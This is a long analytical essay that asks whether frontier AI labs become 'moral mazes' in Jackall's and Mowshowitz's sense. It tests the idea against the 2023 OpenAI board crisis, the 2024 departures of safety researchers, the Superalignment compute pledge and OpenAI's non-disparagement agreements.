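# Are Frontier AI Labs "Moral Mazes"? Judging an Argument About Corporate Culture and Safety

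## What the argument claims and what it predicts about an AI lab

A moral maze is a corporate hierarchy in which doing right means doing what one's superior wants. The term comes from Robert Jackall's *Moral Mazes* (1988), a sociologist's study of managers in large American companies. About thirty years later Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who now covers AI in a newsletter, built a general theory of large organisations on Jackall's book. He calls the worst of these organisations, where competition among managers has displaced the original purpose, immoral mazes.

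Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The maze argument is that as these labs grow they will become mazes, where political skill, appearances and revenue count for more than telling the truth about risks, and so they will handle safety badly. Mowshowitz wrote his theory about big organisations in general, and he and others often criticise AI labs without mentioning mazes, so it is easy to credit the argument to people who have never made it. A complaint about a lab does not necessarily support the maze argument, which starts with a chemical company and a textile company in the early 1980s.

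### What Jackall found

Jackall wanted to know how bureaucracy shapes people's sense of right and wrong. According to Jackall (2009), *Moral Mazes Redux*, his main sites were a major chemical company inside a conglomerate, a major textile company and a large public relations firm. He also gathered material at 36 other corporations that eventually refused him full access, and he studied 18 whistleblowers in 13 organisations. The fieldwork ran from 1980 to 1985. Papadopoulos (2007), in a review of the Greek edition, *Ηθικοί λαβύρινθοι*, reports 143 semi-structured interviews. Jackall used pseudonyms for the companies, calling the textile firm Weft, the chemical firm Alchemy and its parent conglomerate Covenant.

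Jackall calls what he found there patrimonial bureaucracy, a formal hierarchy full of personal ties. A manager formally answers to an office but in practice owes loyalty to the man who holds it (the managers were almost all men). Managers who described their work to an outsider usually began with the name of their boss. A good subordinate warns his boss of trouble early, never contradicts him in public and never goes over his head. In return, the boss protects him, within limits that nobody defines, and may take him along when he is promoted. A former vice-president told Jackall that what is right in a corporation is "what the guy above you wants from you".

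Superiors in this structure take credit and pass blame down to their subordinates. They prefer to state an objective and leave the details to others. An Alchemy executive explained that if he tells a man exactly what to do and it fails, he loses the right to chew him out. Vague orders also let the boss avoid learning awkward details about how his subordinates got the result. When a project succeeds, the most senior person involved takes the credit and shares it as he sees fit. Failures lead to arguments over blame. Jackall reports that after a chemical process failed at a loss of about $50 million, the researchers blamed the engineers for building it badly and the engineers blamed the researchers for a bad idea. Higher-ranking people tend to win these arguments. Alchemy's president once promised the conglomerate far more profit than a recession would allow, reached about 60% of the target,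 and fired a few general managers over the shortfall.

He could do this because, as Jackall said in a published interview (Laroche and Jackall, 2006), big corporations have no system for tracking credit or blame, so both fall on whoever happens to be nearby. A manager who is rising quickly seldom stays in one job long enough to be blamed for what he did there. One young man at Weft held three successive jobs for about six months each, running a mill's night shift and then two weaving departments in different plants. If he had skimped on maintenance in any of them, the problems would have shown up under his successor. Jackall calls this outrunning one's mistakes, and adds that those who manage it sometimes end up with the authority to blame other people for them.

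The book review *Prussia meets Versailles* (2022) retells a case that illustrates all of this. A plant's battery, a bank of ovens for making coke, was large, old and failing. No manager wanted to be responsible for the decision to replace it, so they patched it until it failed completely. Replacing it and dealing with lawsuits and breaches of environmental rules cost more than $100 million in 1979 dollars. The review calls the managers' conduct rational, and from each manager's position it was. A manager who approved a new battery would have had the expense on his own record that year, but if he patched the old one, he had a good chance of moving to another job before it failed.

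This story is uncomfortable for people worried about AI because a safety precaution at a lab takes time and money now, and the delay and expense are attributed to the person who insists on it, while the harm it prevents may come years later or never. But the comparison is an inference. Jackall was not writing about anything like an AI lab, and his evidence has limits even for the companies he did write about. Kirkus Reviews (1988) objected when the book came out that he drew sweeping conclusions from only two firms. He also studied a public relations agency, but three firms is still a small sample, and he studied those three because they let him in. His fieldwork is good evidence that such companies existed and of how they worked, but not of what share of large companies resembles them. Jackall also did not claim to know whether newer kinds of firm are different. He told Laroche that he had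 done no extensive fieldwork in decentralised organisations, though his conversations with people inside them suggested that personal ties might matter even more there.

### Mowshowitz's theory

Mowshowitz wrote a series of posts to explain the mazes that Jackall had described. The *Moral Mazes* index on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning and AI, dates the series from December 2019 to February 2020. Mowshowitz's *Mazes Sequence Summary* (2020) gives the short version.

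Mowshowitz begins by observing that a large company has many middle managers and few posts above them. Past a certain level, he says, everyone assumes that the candidates are about equally able. One of Jackall's managers said that ability hardly separates a vice-president from an executive vice-president. Mowshowitz thinks this belief is absurd, but his theory requires only that managers hold it. If ability cannot decide who rises, politics and visible devotion do.

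Middle managers also find it hard to leave, because their connections, inside knowledge and local status are worth little at another company. In an ordinary competitive market, people who are losing money can quit, so those who stay at least break even. When people can't easily leave, they put in everything they have and most of them still lose, which Mowshowitz calls "super-perfect" competition. Anyone who holds something back, whether evenings with his children or an interest in whether the product works, will tend to lose to a rival who holds back nothing. The winners are therefore those who have given up every other value. Mowshowitz thinks they mostly change what they care about rather than pretend to, because pretending is hard and colleagues are good at spotting it.

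Managers who have been promoted then choose whom to promote next. They want allies they can rely on, so they favour people who consistently put advancement first over those known to care about something else. As a result, the people at the top come to resemble one another, and newcomers learn what it takes to join them. This is selection, a change in an organisation's character through who is hired, promoted, sidelined or leaves. It can happen without anyone conspiring or meaning harm.

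This distorts the information that reaches the top. A middle manager's performance is already hard to measure, and managers who rose by means other than performance have no reason to make it easier. They let records lapse. They pass on good news and soften bad news, because their bosses dislike bad news and may blame whoever delivers it. The chief executive then relies on reports that several layers of people have adjusted to protect themselves. This step matters most to the maze argument, because leaders who never hear that a model is dangerous cannot act on the danger, even if they want to.

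One reader of the series reasonably asked why managers who get results don't fight for clear measurement, since they would gain from it. Mowshowitz allows that opposing forces can win, but he thinks they must keep committing heavy resources, while the careerists support one another by habit. That may be right, but he argues from plausibility and doesn't count how often each side wins. When another reader asked where his picture came from, he listed the book, his own experience, conversations and model-building, and said that none of his direct examples came from technology companies.

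The theory is about competition between managers inside one firm, not between firms, a distinction readers have often missed. One reader pointed out that restaurants compete fiercely and are hardly ever mazes, which is consistent with the theory because a restaurant has no ladder of middle managers to climb. Mowshowitz replied that he had never proposed less competition between companies as a cure. He thinks such competition helps, because mazes work badly and tend to fail, and younger firms take their place. His complaint is that society now props up the old ones. So a fierce race between AI labs is no evidence that any of them is a maze. If anything, being a maze would do a lab more harm in a close race.

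### From companies in general to AI organisations

Raymond Arnold thought the theory was too much for readers to accept at once. His *Recursive Middle Manager Hell* (January 2023) leaves out super-perfect competition and keeps the simpler claim that each added layer of management distorts the organisation.

In a company with only a chief executive and one person who makes widgets, both deal directly with reality, because the executive sees whether the widgets sell and the maker sees whether they work. A middle manager placed between them learns about both only second-hand. With two layers of middle managers, the upper layer reports to the chief executive on what the lower layer has told it. With three, the people in the middle layer never speak to anyone who deals directly with a real problem, and there are enough ranks for promotion to be worth pursuing for its own sake. Since nobody above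 can check the work, promotion depends on signs of progress that are easy to show to a superior, so people start working to produce those signs.

"Recursive" refers to what Arnold thinks happens next, as newcomers learn from the people already there. One generation does work that looks valuable, the next pretends to do such work, and eventually the pretence becomes the normal way of talking. He treats each stage as a separate hypothesis that a reader can accept or reject independently.

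Arnold's evidence is a handful of anecdotes. The most telling is about a friend at a company of about 500 people, whose new manager misreported the team's numbers and sometimes lied. The manager's boss had previously been the friend's own manager, and a good one. As Arnold remembers it, she still waited months to raise the problem, and the boss was too busy to do anything. In another anecdote, Arnold and a man in a different Spotify office discovered that they were building overlapping tools, and each found reasons to keep his own. Both carried on for about another year, and neither tool ever quite worked. These stories make the mechanism believable but don't show how strong it is. Arnold acknowledges this, calling the arguments "pretty abstract and handwavy", and thinks it reasonable for people to trust their own experience of organisations instead.

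Arnold's conclusion about AI concerns effective altruist groups (which try to find the most useful ways of doing good) and organisations working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. It is easy to tell whether a widget works, but people disagree about what counts as progress in alignment, so an alignment organisation that loses touch with its problem may not notice for years. Arnold argues that such organisations must avoid becoming mazes and should think hard about the downsides before hiring more people. Critics of the labs have to take a further step to apply this to a frontier lab with a large sales operation. That step seems fair for the lab's safety teams, whose results are just as hard to check. It is less clearly fair for the people who train and sell models, since customers tell them fairly quickly when a model is bad.

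Alex Ray, who worked at OpenAI, took that step explicitly in a short note on the same forum. He wrote that a moral maze will probably deploy AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. The replies discuss Facebook's turn to the "metaverse", so the exchange dates from late 2021 or later. Ray names the theory and takes it directly from Jackall's book. He argues that any company of nontrivial size begins to take on the features of a maze, so a company that says it will be different has a lot to prove. He concludes that people in a maze will make the decisions about deploying AGI, and that anyone planning for safety should plan for that.

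Ray thinks some safety strategies will almost certainly fail in such a company, including relying on everyone there to come to understand the risks of AGI thoroughly. He does not explain why, but the battery example suggests a reason. The managers at that plant had enough information about the battery, but none had a reason to be the one who acted on it. If an AI lab has the same problem, more understanding will not fix it. A rule that automatically halts a launch when a test fails might work better, because no manager would have to take responsibility for stopping it.

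Ray's premise is weaker than his conclusion. Companies could "begin to take on" the features of a maze without most of them ever getting far, and we can't tell from Jackall's three firms how far the typical company gets. Ray presents the claim as a sensible starting assumption, which is fair as long as evidence about a particular lab can change it. Two obvious things to examine are the role of founders, who one reply to Ray thought could override a maze, and whether the labs have enough layers of management to be mazes at all.

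### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says that an AI lab has turned into a maze may have any of three things in mind.

One is careerism inside the firm. Managers slant their reports and avoid hard decisions because their advancement depends on it. Jackall, Mowshowitz and Arnold describe this careerism, and the maze argument requires it.

Commercial pressure from outside is a separate matter. Investors want revenue, customers want the new model and a rival is about to release one, so the lab cuts its safety testing short. This could happen even in a company of ten people who have no middle managers and are honest with one another.

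The problem may instead be a chief executive who misleads people or doesn't care much about safety. A firm could have such a leader even if it had no careerists and no competitors.

The three can reinforce one another. Jackall's account of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, combines two of them. Bosses demand quick results and nobody traces blame, so Jackall thinks it natural that people take the money and leave. A leader's character also matters more in a maze than elsewhere, because when everyone does what the person above them wants, much depends on what the person at the top wants. Jackall observes that the standards a leader sets usually last only as long as the leader stays. It still helps to keep the claims separate, because they call for different remedies. Removing layers of management doesn't ease the pressure from a rival's release date, and replacing the chief executive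 leaves the same middle managers in place.

Asking who knew what is often the quickest way to tell these explanations apart. In a moral maze, bad news gets lost on its way up, and the chief executive may be the last to hear it. If commercial pressure is the cause, a warning can reach the top intact, and people discuss it but go ahead with the launch for reasons that anyone in the room could state. If the leader is the problem, distorted information tends to start with the leader and spread to the staff, the board or the public.

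The likelihood ratio of an observation is how much more probable it is if one explanation is true than if another is. Suppose warnings get softened on their way up the hierarchy in 60 of every 100 mazes and in 20 of every 100 other firms. The ratio is then 3, so someone who thought a firm was equally likely to be a maze or not should, after seeing softened warnings, think it three times as likely to be a maze as not. Careerism, commercial pressure and a reckless leader all make it about equally probable that a lab will release a model before its safety tests are finished. The ratio between any two of these explanations is therefore close to 1, and such a release, however damning it looks, gives almost no help in choosing between them.

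The tests below are inferences from the claims of the writers above, none of whom set out tests of this kind. The entries are rough judgments.

| Observation at a lab | Careerism inside | Commercial pressure | One leader's character | Tells them apart? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The lab releases a model before safety tests are finished | Likely | Likely | Likely | No |
| Safety staff leave, saying that products come first | Likely | Likely | Likely | No |
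| Warnings grow milder at each layer, and the chief executive hears late | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely | **Yes**, for careerism |
| Managers win promotion before their projects' faults come to light | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely | **Yes**, for careerism |
| A full warning reaches the top, and executives overrule it because of a rival or a funding round | Unlikely | Likely | Possible | **Yes**, against careerism |
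| Caution returns when the race or the need for money eases | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely | **Yes**, for commercial pressure |
| The chief executive withholds facts from the board or the staff | Possible | Possible | Likely | **Partly**, for the leader |
| Conduct changes soon after a new chief executive arrives, with the same managers in place | Possible | Unlikely | Likely | **Partly**, against commercial pressure |

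## Reading the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis

The best-documented power struggle inside a frontier lab took place at OpenAI. Its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and agreed to take him back within five days. Several of the people involved have since described the episode under oath.

At the time, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, including the business that sold ChatGPT, and its directors were supposed to put safe and beneficial AGI ahead of profit. Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI. Altman and the president, Greg Brockman, ran the company, and Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist. The three outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, the head of Quora; Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Three other directors had left earlier that year, and Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just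 yet* (2023) reported that the remaining six had failed to agree on any replacements.

In October Toner and two colleagues published a paper on how countries and companies signal their intentions about AI. They compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic and blamed ChatGPT for setting off a race. Altman reprimanded Toner and told colleagues by email that the paper was dangerous to OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Senior people at OpenAI, including Sutskever, then discussed whether she should go.

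On Friday 17 November the other four directors fired Altman and took Brockman off the board. They said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Brockman quit in protest. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. According to Fortune (2023), she moved to rehire Altman. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. In a letter, staff warned that they might leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. An early version had 505 signatures, and more than nine in ten employees eventually signed. On 21 November the two sides settled on a new board made up of D'Angelo, former Salesforce co-chief executive Bret Taylor and former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers. Altman got his job back but not, at first,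 his board seat.

### Mowshowitz's reading and the replies to it

Mowshowitz published his account within days and described the crisis as a fight over who controlled OpenAI. He argued that Altman had remade the company over several years by hiring people who wanted to build and sell products fast and would be loyal to him personally. In this account, Altman could count on two board votes, his own and Brockman's, and Toner's paper gave him a pretext for removing a director who stood in his way. With her gone, he could have filled the empty seats with allies. Sutskever's willingness to vote against him gave the other directors a majority that they might not have had again.

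Mowshowitz did not mention mazes, and the hiring he described differs from selection in a maze, though the two sound similar. Selection in a maze happens without anyone having to plan it, but in his account of OpenAI, Altman deliberately chose people who shared his plans. Mowshowitz also thought Altman sincerely believed that his way was best for everyone, whereas the winners in a maze no longer care about anything except winning.

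Some readers doubted that outsiders could know who had started the fight. One objected that Mowshowitz had presented an inference about motives as an observation. Another noticed that The New York Times, an important source for the quarrel over the paper, had implied but never stated that the quarrel led to the firing.

Other readers blamed the board. They asked why the four directors had to either fire Altman or surrender to him, when they could have called a meeting of all six and heard his answer, or used their majority to fill the vacant seats. Mowshowitz replied that filling the seats with Altman still in charge would have amounted to a vote of no confidence and risked retaliation. That may be right, and Platformer's sources also said the directors hurried because they expected him to muster enormous resources against them. But this doesn't excuse the directors' silence after the firing.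 One reader compared them to people who set off a building's sprinklers and then won't say where the fire was. Mowshowitz agreed that they had completely failed to explain themselves.

### What has come out since

The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to review the affair, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The lawyers had reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. They concluded that the old board had lost trust in Altman, and that concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances had not driven its decision. They accepted that the old board's public statement gave its real reasons. They also found that the old board had acted in a rush and without a full inquiry, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman rejoined the board after the review.

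OpenAI did not publish a full report, and it had an obvious interest in clearing the chief executive it had just taken back. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16* (April 2026), calls the investigation "mostly fake" but agrees with its main finding about motive. Shear also said during the crisis that the directors did not act over any specific disagreement about safety. Since Altman's defenders and critics both say the firing was about trust, that is probably true.

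Sutskever testified on 1 October 2025 in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another co-founder, brought against OpenAI. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had been waiting until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman. At the request of the three outside directors, he wrote a 52-page memo. He began it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it only to those directors, as a disappearing email, because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions he would find a way to make them disappear.

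The same testimony shows how little the board had prepared. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. One accusation was that Altman had misrepresented what the company's lawyer had said about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed review by an internal safety board. Sutskever had never asked the lawyer, and admitted that he did not know whether the model had been reviewed. He suggested people the directors might want to talk to, but knew of no sign that anyone had talked to them. He called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. He was also critical of Toner. He thought her paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and had at one point supported her removal.

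Later reporting has filled some of the gaps. Mowshowitz revisited the case in *OpenAI #12* (2025), after Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal published a long investigation. In Hagey's account, the lawyer did deny saying what Altman attributed to him. Altman also told the board that its safety reviewers had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, when Toner could find approval for only one. He told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, which McCauley had never said, and he promised both Sutskever and another scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that they could direct the company's research. Mowshowitz concludes that these were ordinary misdeeds of a chief executive, bad enough to justify firing him, and that Altman's allies invented the story of a plot by people worried about AI safety. He is less impressed than before with Altman's political skill, because Altman let three allies leave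 the board without replacing them.

The New Yorker published its own investigation, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, in April 2026. It drew on memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 and now runs Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the reporters' description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Farrow and Marantz found no single decisive document, and many of the incidents would look trivial alone. Amodei is now a competitor, but he was still Altman's colleague when he wrote that the problem with OpenAI was Altman himself.

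Musk's case came to trial a few weeks later. Murati, who by Hagey's account had taken a long list of complaints about Altman to the board before the firing, testified that he would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Altman denied being dishonest. He spoke of misunderstandings and told the court that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported. Musk's suit was about whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman misled his directors.

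### How well the maze theory fits

Middle managers hardly appear in the crisis. The people who complained, misled one another or changed sides were the chief executive, his closest colleagues and the directors. Nobody has described a manager who was promoted before his project's faults came to light, or a warning that became milder at each layer of management.

The way information moved is stronger evidence against the maze argument. In a maze the chief executive may be the last to hear bad news, but at OpenAI, Altman seems to have known it and not told the board. Mowshowitz repeats a New Yorker story in which an employee took McCauley aside after a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of a model there without completing a required safety review. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it.

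Two details do suggest something more like a maze. Murati complained to Altman about his management, and by Hagey's account he responded by bringing the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until Murati said she would not share her feedback with the board. Jackall's managers would have recognised the lesson that it is risky to bring a boss bad news. Murati also objected that Brockman, who reported to her, went round her to Altman whenever they disagreed. That breaks the rule among Jackall's managers against going over a boss's head, but it fits Jackall's larger point that personal ties can count for more than the organisation chart.

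The other detail is McCauley's testimony, reported by The Mendocino Voice (2026), that the board had been hearing about a "toxic culture" in which others were "copying" Altman's dishonesty. This is the closest thing in the record to Arnold's account of newcomers learning bad habits from the people already there. If the copying went far down the company, it would support the maze argument. But McCauley was passing on what the board had heard, and the report does not make clear who the copiers were or whether copying helped their careers. People could also imitate a dishonest leader in a company where promotion was not worth pursuing.

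### Whether founders are an exception

OpenAI had a co-founder in charge, unlike the companies Jackall studied. One person who replied to Ray's note about AGI and moral mazes argued that companies still run by their founders are unusually able to change direction, so the founder's personality and convictions predict what such a company does better than any general theory of mazes. His example was Facebook's turn to the metaverse, which he doubted a maze could have carried out. He later allowed that big founder-led companies are mazes for the typical employee, and that only the founder has enough standing to override the maze.

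Ray agreed that founders are a partial exception, and that it is probably slightly better for AI safety if they stay longer. He thought the people at the top of large technology companies are either founders or people who won the climb through a maze, and he would take Facebook's founder over a typical replacement. But he denied that a founder's presence shows that a company is not a maze. Founders still rely on the hierarchy for information and support when they make decisions, so a founder with firm convictions may be acting on filtered information.

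Altman's return supports the first half of this exchange. Most of the company threatened to follow him out, which would rarely happen for a hired manager whom the board had dismissed. Ray's reply also holds, because it concerns what Altman heard from people below him, and the inquiries were about what he told other people. The exception also gives no assurance about safety. If a founder's character decides what a lab does, safety depends on who the founder is, and Sutskever was not hopeful about that. He testified that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be someone very good at power, and that choosing among them will be like choosing between politicians.

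### Money as the explanation

Some writers on AI governance attribute the outcome to OpenAI's dependence on its backers rather than to careerists or a dishonest leader. Training frontier models costs so much that a lab needs investors and companies that supply computing power, and they will not keep funding a lab that may refuse to make money. A board that gets in their way therefore loses, whatever its legal powers. When OpenAI's directors tried to change course, Microsoft came close to taking the staff and the work within days. On this view, any chief executive with the same backers would have won, so it is a mistake to dwell on Altman's character.

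This is a good explanation of why Altman came back. Employees held shares whose value depended on the company surviving, and Microsoft's offer made their threat to leave believable. It also weakens Mowshowitz's point about loyal hires, since people may sign such a letter to protect their savings or because their colleagues have signed. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reported that Sutskever, who also signed, told the court he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed. His signature certainly did not show loyalty to Altman, and by his own account he did not sign for money either, since he said he had not been worried about losing his shares.

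Money does not explain the firing. WilmerHale found that neither the pace of development nor the company's finances was the reason, and Shear said he would not have taken the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models. Needing Microsoft's money would not give anyone a reason to promise two scientists control of the same research. People with different interests also complained about the same behaviour over several years, which is hard to attribute to investors.

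Of the three rival claims, the crisis gives most support to the one about a leader's character, which explains Altman's firing, while commercial pressure explains much of his return. The support for the character claim is only moderate, because a chief executive in a moral maze might also mislead his board. The crisis gives very little support to the claim about careerism. Someone who already suspected that OpenAI was becoming a moral maze need not drop the idea, though, because apart from McCauley's remark about copying, there is hardly any evidence about staff below the executives.

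## Reading the 2024 departures and Jan Leike's statement

Several of the people who left OpenAI in 2024 were researchers, so we can learn from their departures about the company below the executive level. Jan Leike, who ran the Superalignment team with Sutskever, gave the fullest public explanation. OpenAI formed the team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and dissolved it in May 2024 when the two men left.

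### What Leike said, and the reply

When Sutskever left, he said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI under Altman, Brockman and Murati. Leike at first posted only that he had resigned. On 17 May he explained why in a statement that Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Exodus* (2024) reproduces in full.

Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point. He wanted the company to put much more effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including their security, monitoring, alignment and effects on society. For some months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He wrote that over the past years "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny ...". He ended by telling OpenAI's staff he believed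 they could change the culture.

Leike did not name Altman, mention the board crisis, or accuse anyone of lying. He also didn't describe any manager suppressing a warning or putting a career ahead of the work. Mowshowitz went beyond what Leike said when he took the statement to show that OpenAI's culture had become toxic and presumed that GPT-4o, a model released that week, was one of the "shiny products".

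Leike's case counts slightly against the maze argument. He was an executive and, by his own account, had been arguing with the leadership for a long time, so they had heard his objection. In a maze, it would more likely have been softened or lost on the way up. But he didn't say why they disagreed with him, which would be the most useful thing to know.

Altman replied that Leike was right, that OpenAI had a lot more to do and that it was committed to doing it. He and Brockman then posted a longer answer, which pointed to OpenAI's efforts to raise awareness of AGI's risks, its work on releasing GPT-4 safely and its Preparedness Framework, a procedure for assessing dangerous models. They said they did not know when future systems would meet their safety bar, and that it was fine if meeting it delayed releases. They did not mention compute or the team they had just dissolved. Mowshowitz thought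 the answer contained nothing new. People can at least hold OpenAI to the remark about delays, but it doesn't address Leike's complaint about resources.

### The promise of computing power

That complaint was awkward for OpenAI because its *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which Leike and Sutskever wrote, had publicly committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. Leike remarked at the time that 20% was not a small amount, as AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) reported.

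The 20% promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and would not grow with the company. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and promised 20 of them. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *OpenAI's Safety Team Exodus*, Mowshowitz expected OpenAI to have ten times as much compute within two years. The 20 units would then be 2% of the total. If they had to last all four years, each year's share would be five units, or 0.5% of that larger total.

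OpenAI never settled what its pledge of 20% of its computing power meant. A source told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, that nobody had given the team a way to calculate the figure. It might have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the fourth year. OpenAI also pledged the computing power to the problem of aligning superintelligence and expected many teams to contribute, although it called the Superalignment team its main bet. Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, describes a pledge of 20% of the company's computing resources to that one team, which is more than OpenAI had promised in writing.

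There is good evidence that the team was short of compute. Kahn spoke to about six people familiar with its work, and all said it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got a much smaller share of a budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. When it asked for extra capacity between budgets, executives routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, relayed the refusals, and Murati was among those involved in the decisions. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

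It is less clear that OpenAI broke the exact terms of its promise. Less than a year had passed, and if OpenAI meant to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, it would not yet have broken them. That reading is generous, though, because OpenAI had by then dissolved the team. The promise was small, which also makes the refusals look worse. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, found it strange that OpenAI would let people leave, and let the story grow so big, over a few percentage points of compute.

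Some of these details support the maze argument and others count against it. The refusals came from senior executives who knew what the team wanted, so they look like a decision about priorities. But Kahn's sources said that Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough political capital to win compute for it. Five of them said the shortage grew worse after the board crisis, when Sutskever stopped coming to work. Jackall's managers would have expected this, since in their companies a group's fortunes depended on its patron's. However, another source said the trouble began when the team did, while Sutskever still had his standing. The promise was also vague, and bosses in Jackall's companies similarly set a goal and left the details open. If nobody can calculate what a team is owed, it is hard to blame anyone for failing to provide it. Neither Kahn nor Leike draws this comparison,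 and a company in a hurry could write a vague promise without intending to avoid blame.

### How many people left

Mowshowitz lists seven safety researchers who left within six months and compares that number with a Superalignment team of about 20. Some of the seven worked outside that team, so the list does not show that it lost a third of its members. Two of the seven did not choose to leave.

| Person | Team | How they left | Reason given in public by May 2024 |
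| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ilya Sutskever | Superalignment, co-leader | Resigned | A new project |
| Jan Leike | Superalignment, co-leader | Resigned | Priorities, compute and safety culture |
| William Saunders | Superalignment | Resigned | "No comment" |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Superalignment | Fired | OpenAI alleged that he had leaked information |
| Pavel Izmailov | Not stated | Fired | OpenAI alleged that he had leaked information |
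| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance research | Resigned | Lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly |
| Ryan Lowe | Not stated | Left | None, beyond having other projects |

Only four of the seven clearly belonged to the team, or 20% of a team of 20. Even that may be too high, because Kahn reports that about 25 people remained when OpenAI dissolved the team. The figure of 20 came from an interview Leike had given about six months earlier, so the team had probably grown since. The loss was still serious because both of the team's leaders left. Two of the seven had publicly blamed OpenAI's approach to safety by the end of May.

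Kokotajlo gave Goldman (2024) a different count in August for *Exodus at OpenAI*. He said about 16 remained of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety anywhere in the company. That is a loss of about 14 people, or 47%, over several months of 2024. His count covers a wider group than the Superalignment team and a later period. Those who had left by then included John Schulman, a co-founder who had taken over Leike's responsibilities in May.

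Kokotajlo is a critic of OpenAI and his numbers are estimates, but he named many of the people, and in the remarks Goldman quotes, a spokesperson responding to the article did not dispute the figures. Researchers at AI labs change jobs often, and Kokotajlo didn't say what share of OpenAI's other researchers left over the same months, so there is nothing to compare his count with. He also couldn't speak for everyone's reasons for leaving. He thought people were giving up one by one, without coordinating, and he said some who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work.

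OpenAI has since reorganised this kind of work again. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes the end of a seven-person team OpenAI created in September 2024 to promote its mission. In August 2026, Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The mission alignment case at least makes it harder to attribute the events of 2024 purely to Sutskever's quarrel with Altman. But Altman was in charge throughout, so it doesn't show whether the cause was him or the organisation.

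### Why leavers' silence says little

Most of the people who left gave no reason, but their silence is poor evidence that they had no serious complaint. OpenAI's exit agreements included a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids a person to criticise a company.

Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, found out how the arrangement worked, and Mowshowitz quotes her findings and the contract's wording. Many employees earned more from units that entitled them to a share of OpenAI's profits than from their salaries. The papers they signed on joining said that anyone who left had to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose these units, including those already earned. A general release is usually just a promise not to sue, so few people worried about it. But the document OpenAI gave them when they left also barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, even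 on the basis of public information, and from revealing that the agreement existed. Even those who signed might be unable to sell their units, because they could do so only at events run by OpenAI, which could exclude them.

Kokotajlo refused to sign and expected to lose units worth 85% of his family's net worth. A person close to the company told Piper that nobody before him was known to have refused.

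Suppose, for illustration, that half of all unhappy leavers would normally speak up and that contented ones never complain. A contented leaver is then twice as likely to stay silent as an unhappy one, a likelihood ratio of 2. If an agreement silences all but 5% of the unhappy leavers, the ratio falls to about 1.05, and an outsider can learn almost nothing from silence. Praise is hardly better evidence, because the agreement allowed it. In his farewell, Sutskever expressed confidence in Altman's leadership, six months after he had accused Altman of a pattern of lying in his memo to the directors. Saunders had declined to say why he resigned, but by August he and Kokotajlo had written to a California state senator that OpenAI's objections to an AI safety bill did not seem to be in good faith.

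Altman apologised on 18 May. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that he had not known about the provision, and that worried former staff could contact him. Mowshowitz did not believe that he hadn't known, and pointed out that a threat is effective if everyone gives in to it. Days later, Business Insider reported, Vox published company documents from April 2023 that included the power to cancel equity and bore Altman's signature. Gizmodo concluded that he did know. He had approved papers containing the power by signing them, but chief executives sign many papers that they haven't read closely. OpenAI backed away from the agreements after the publicity.

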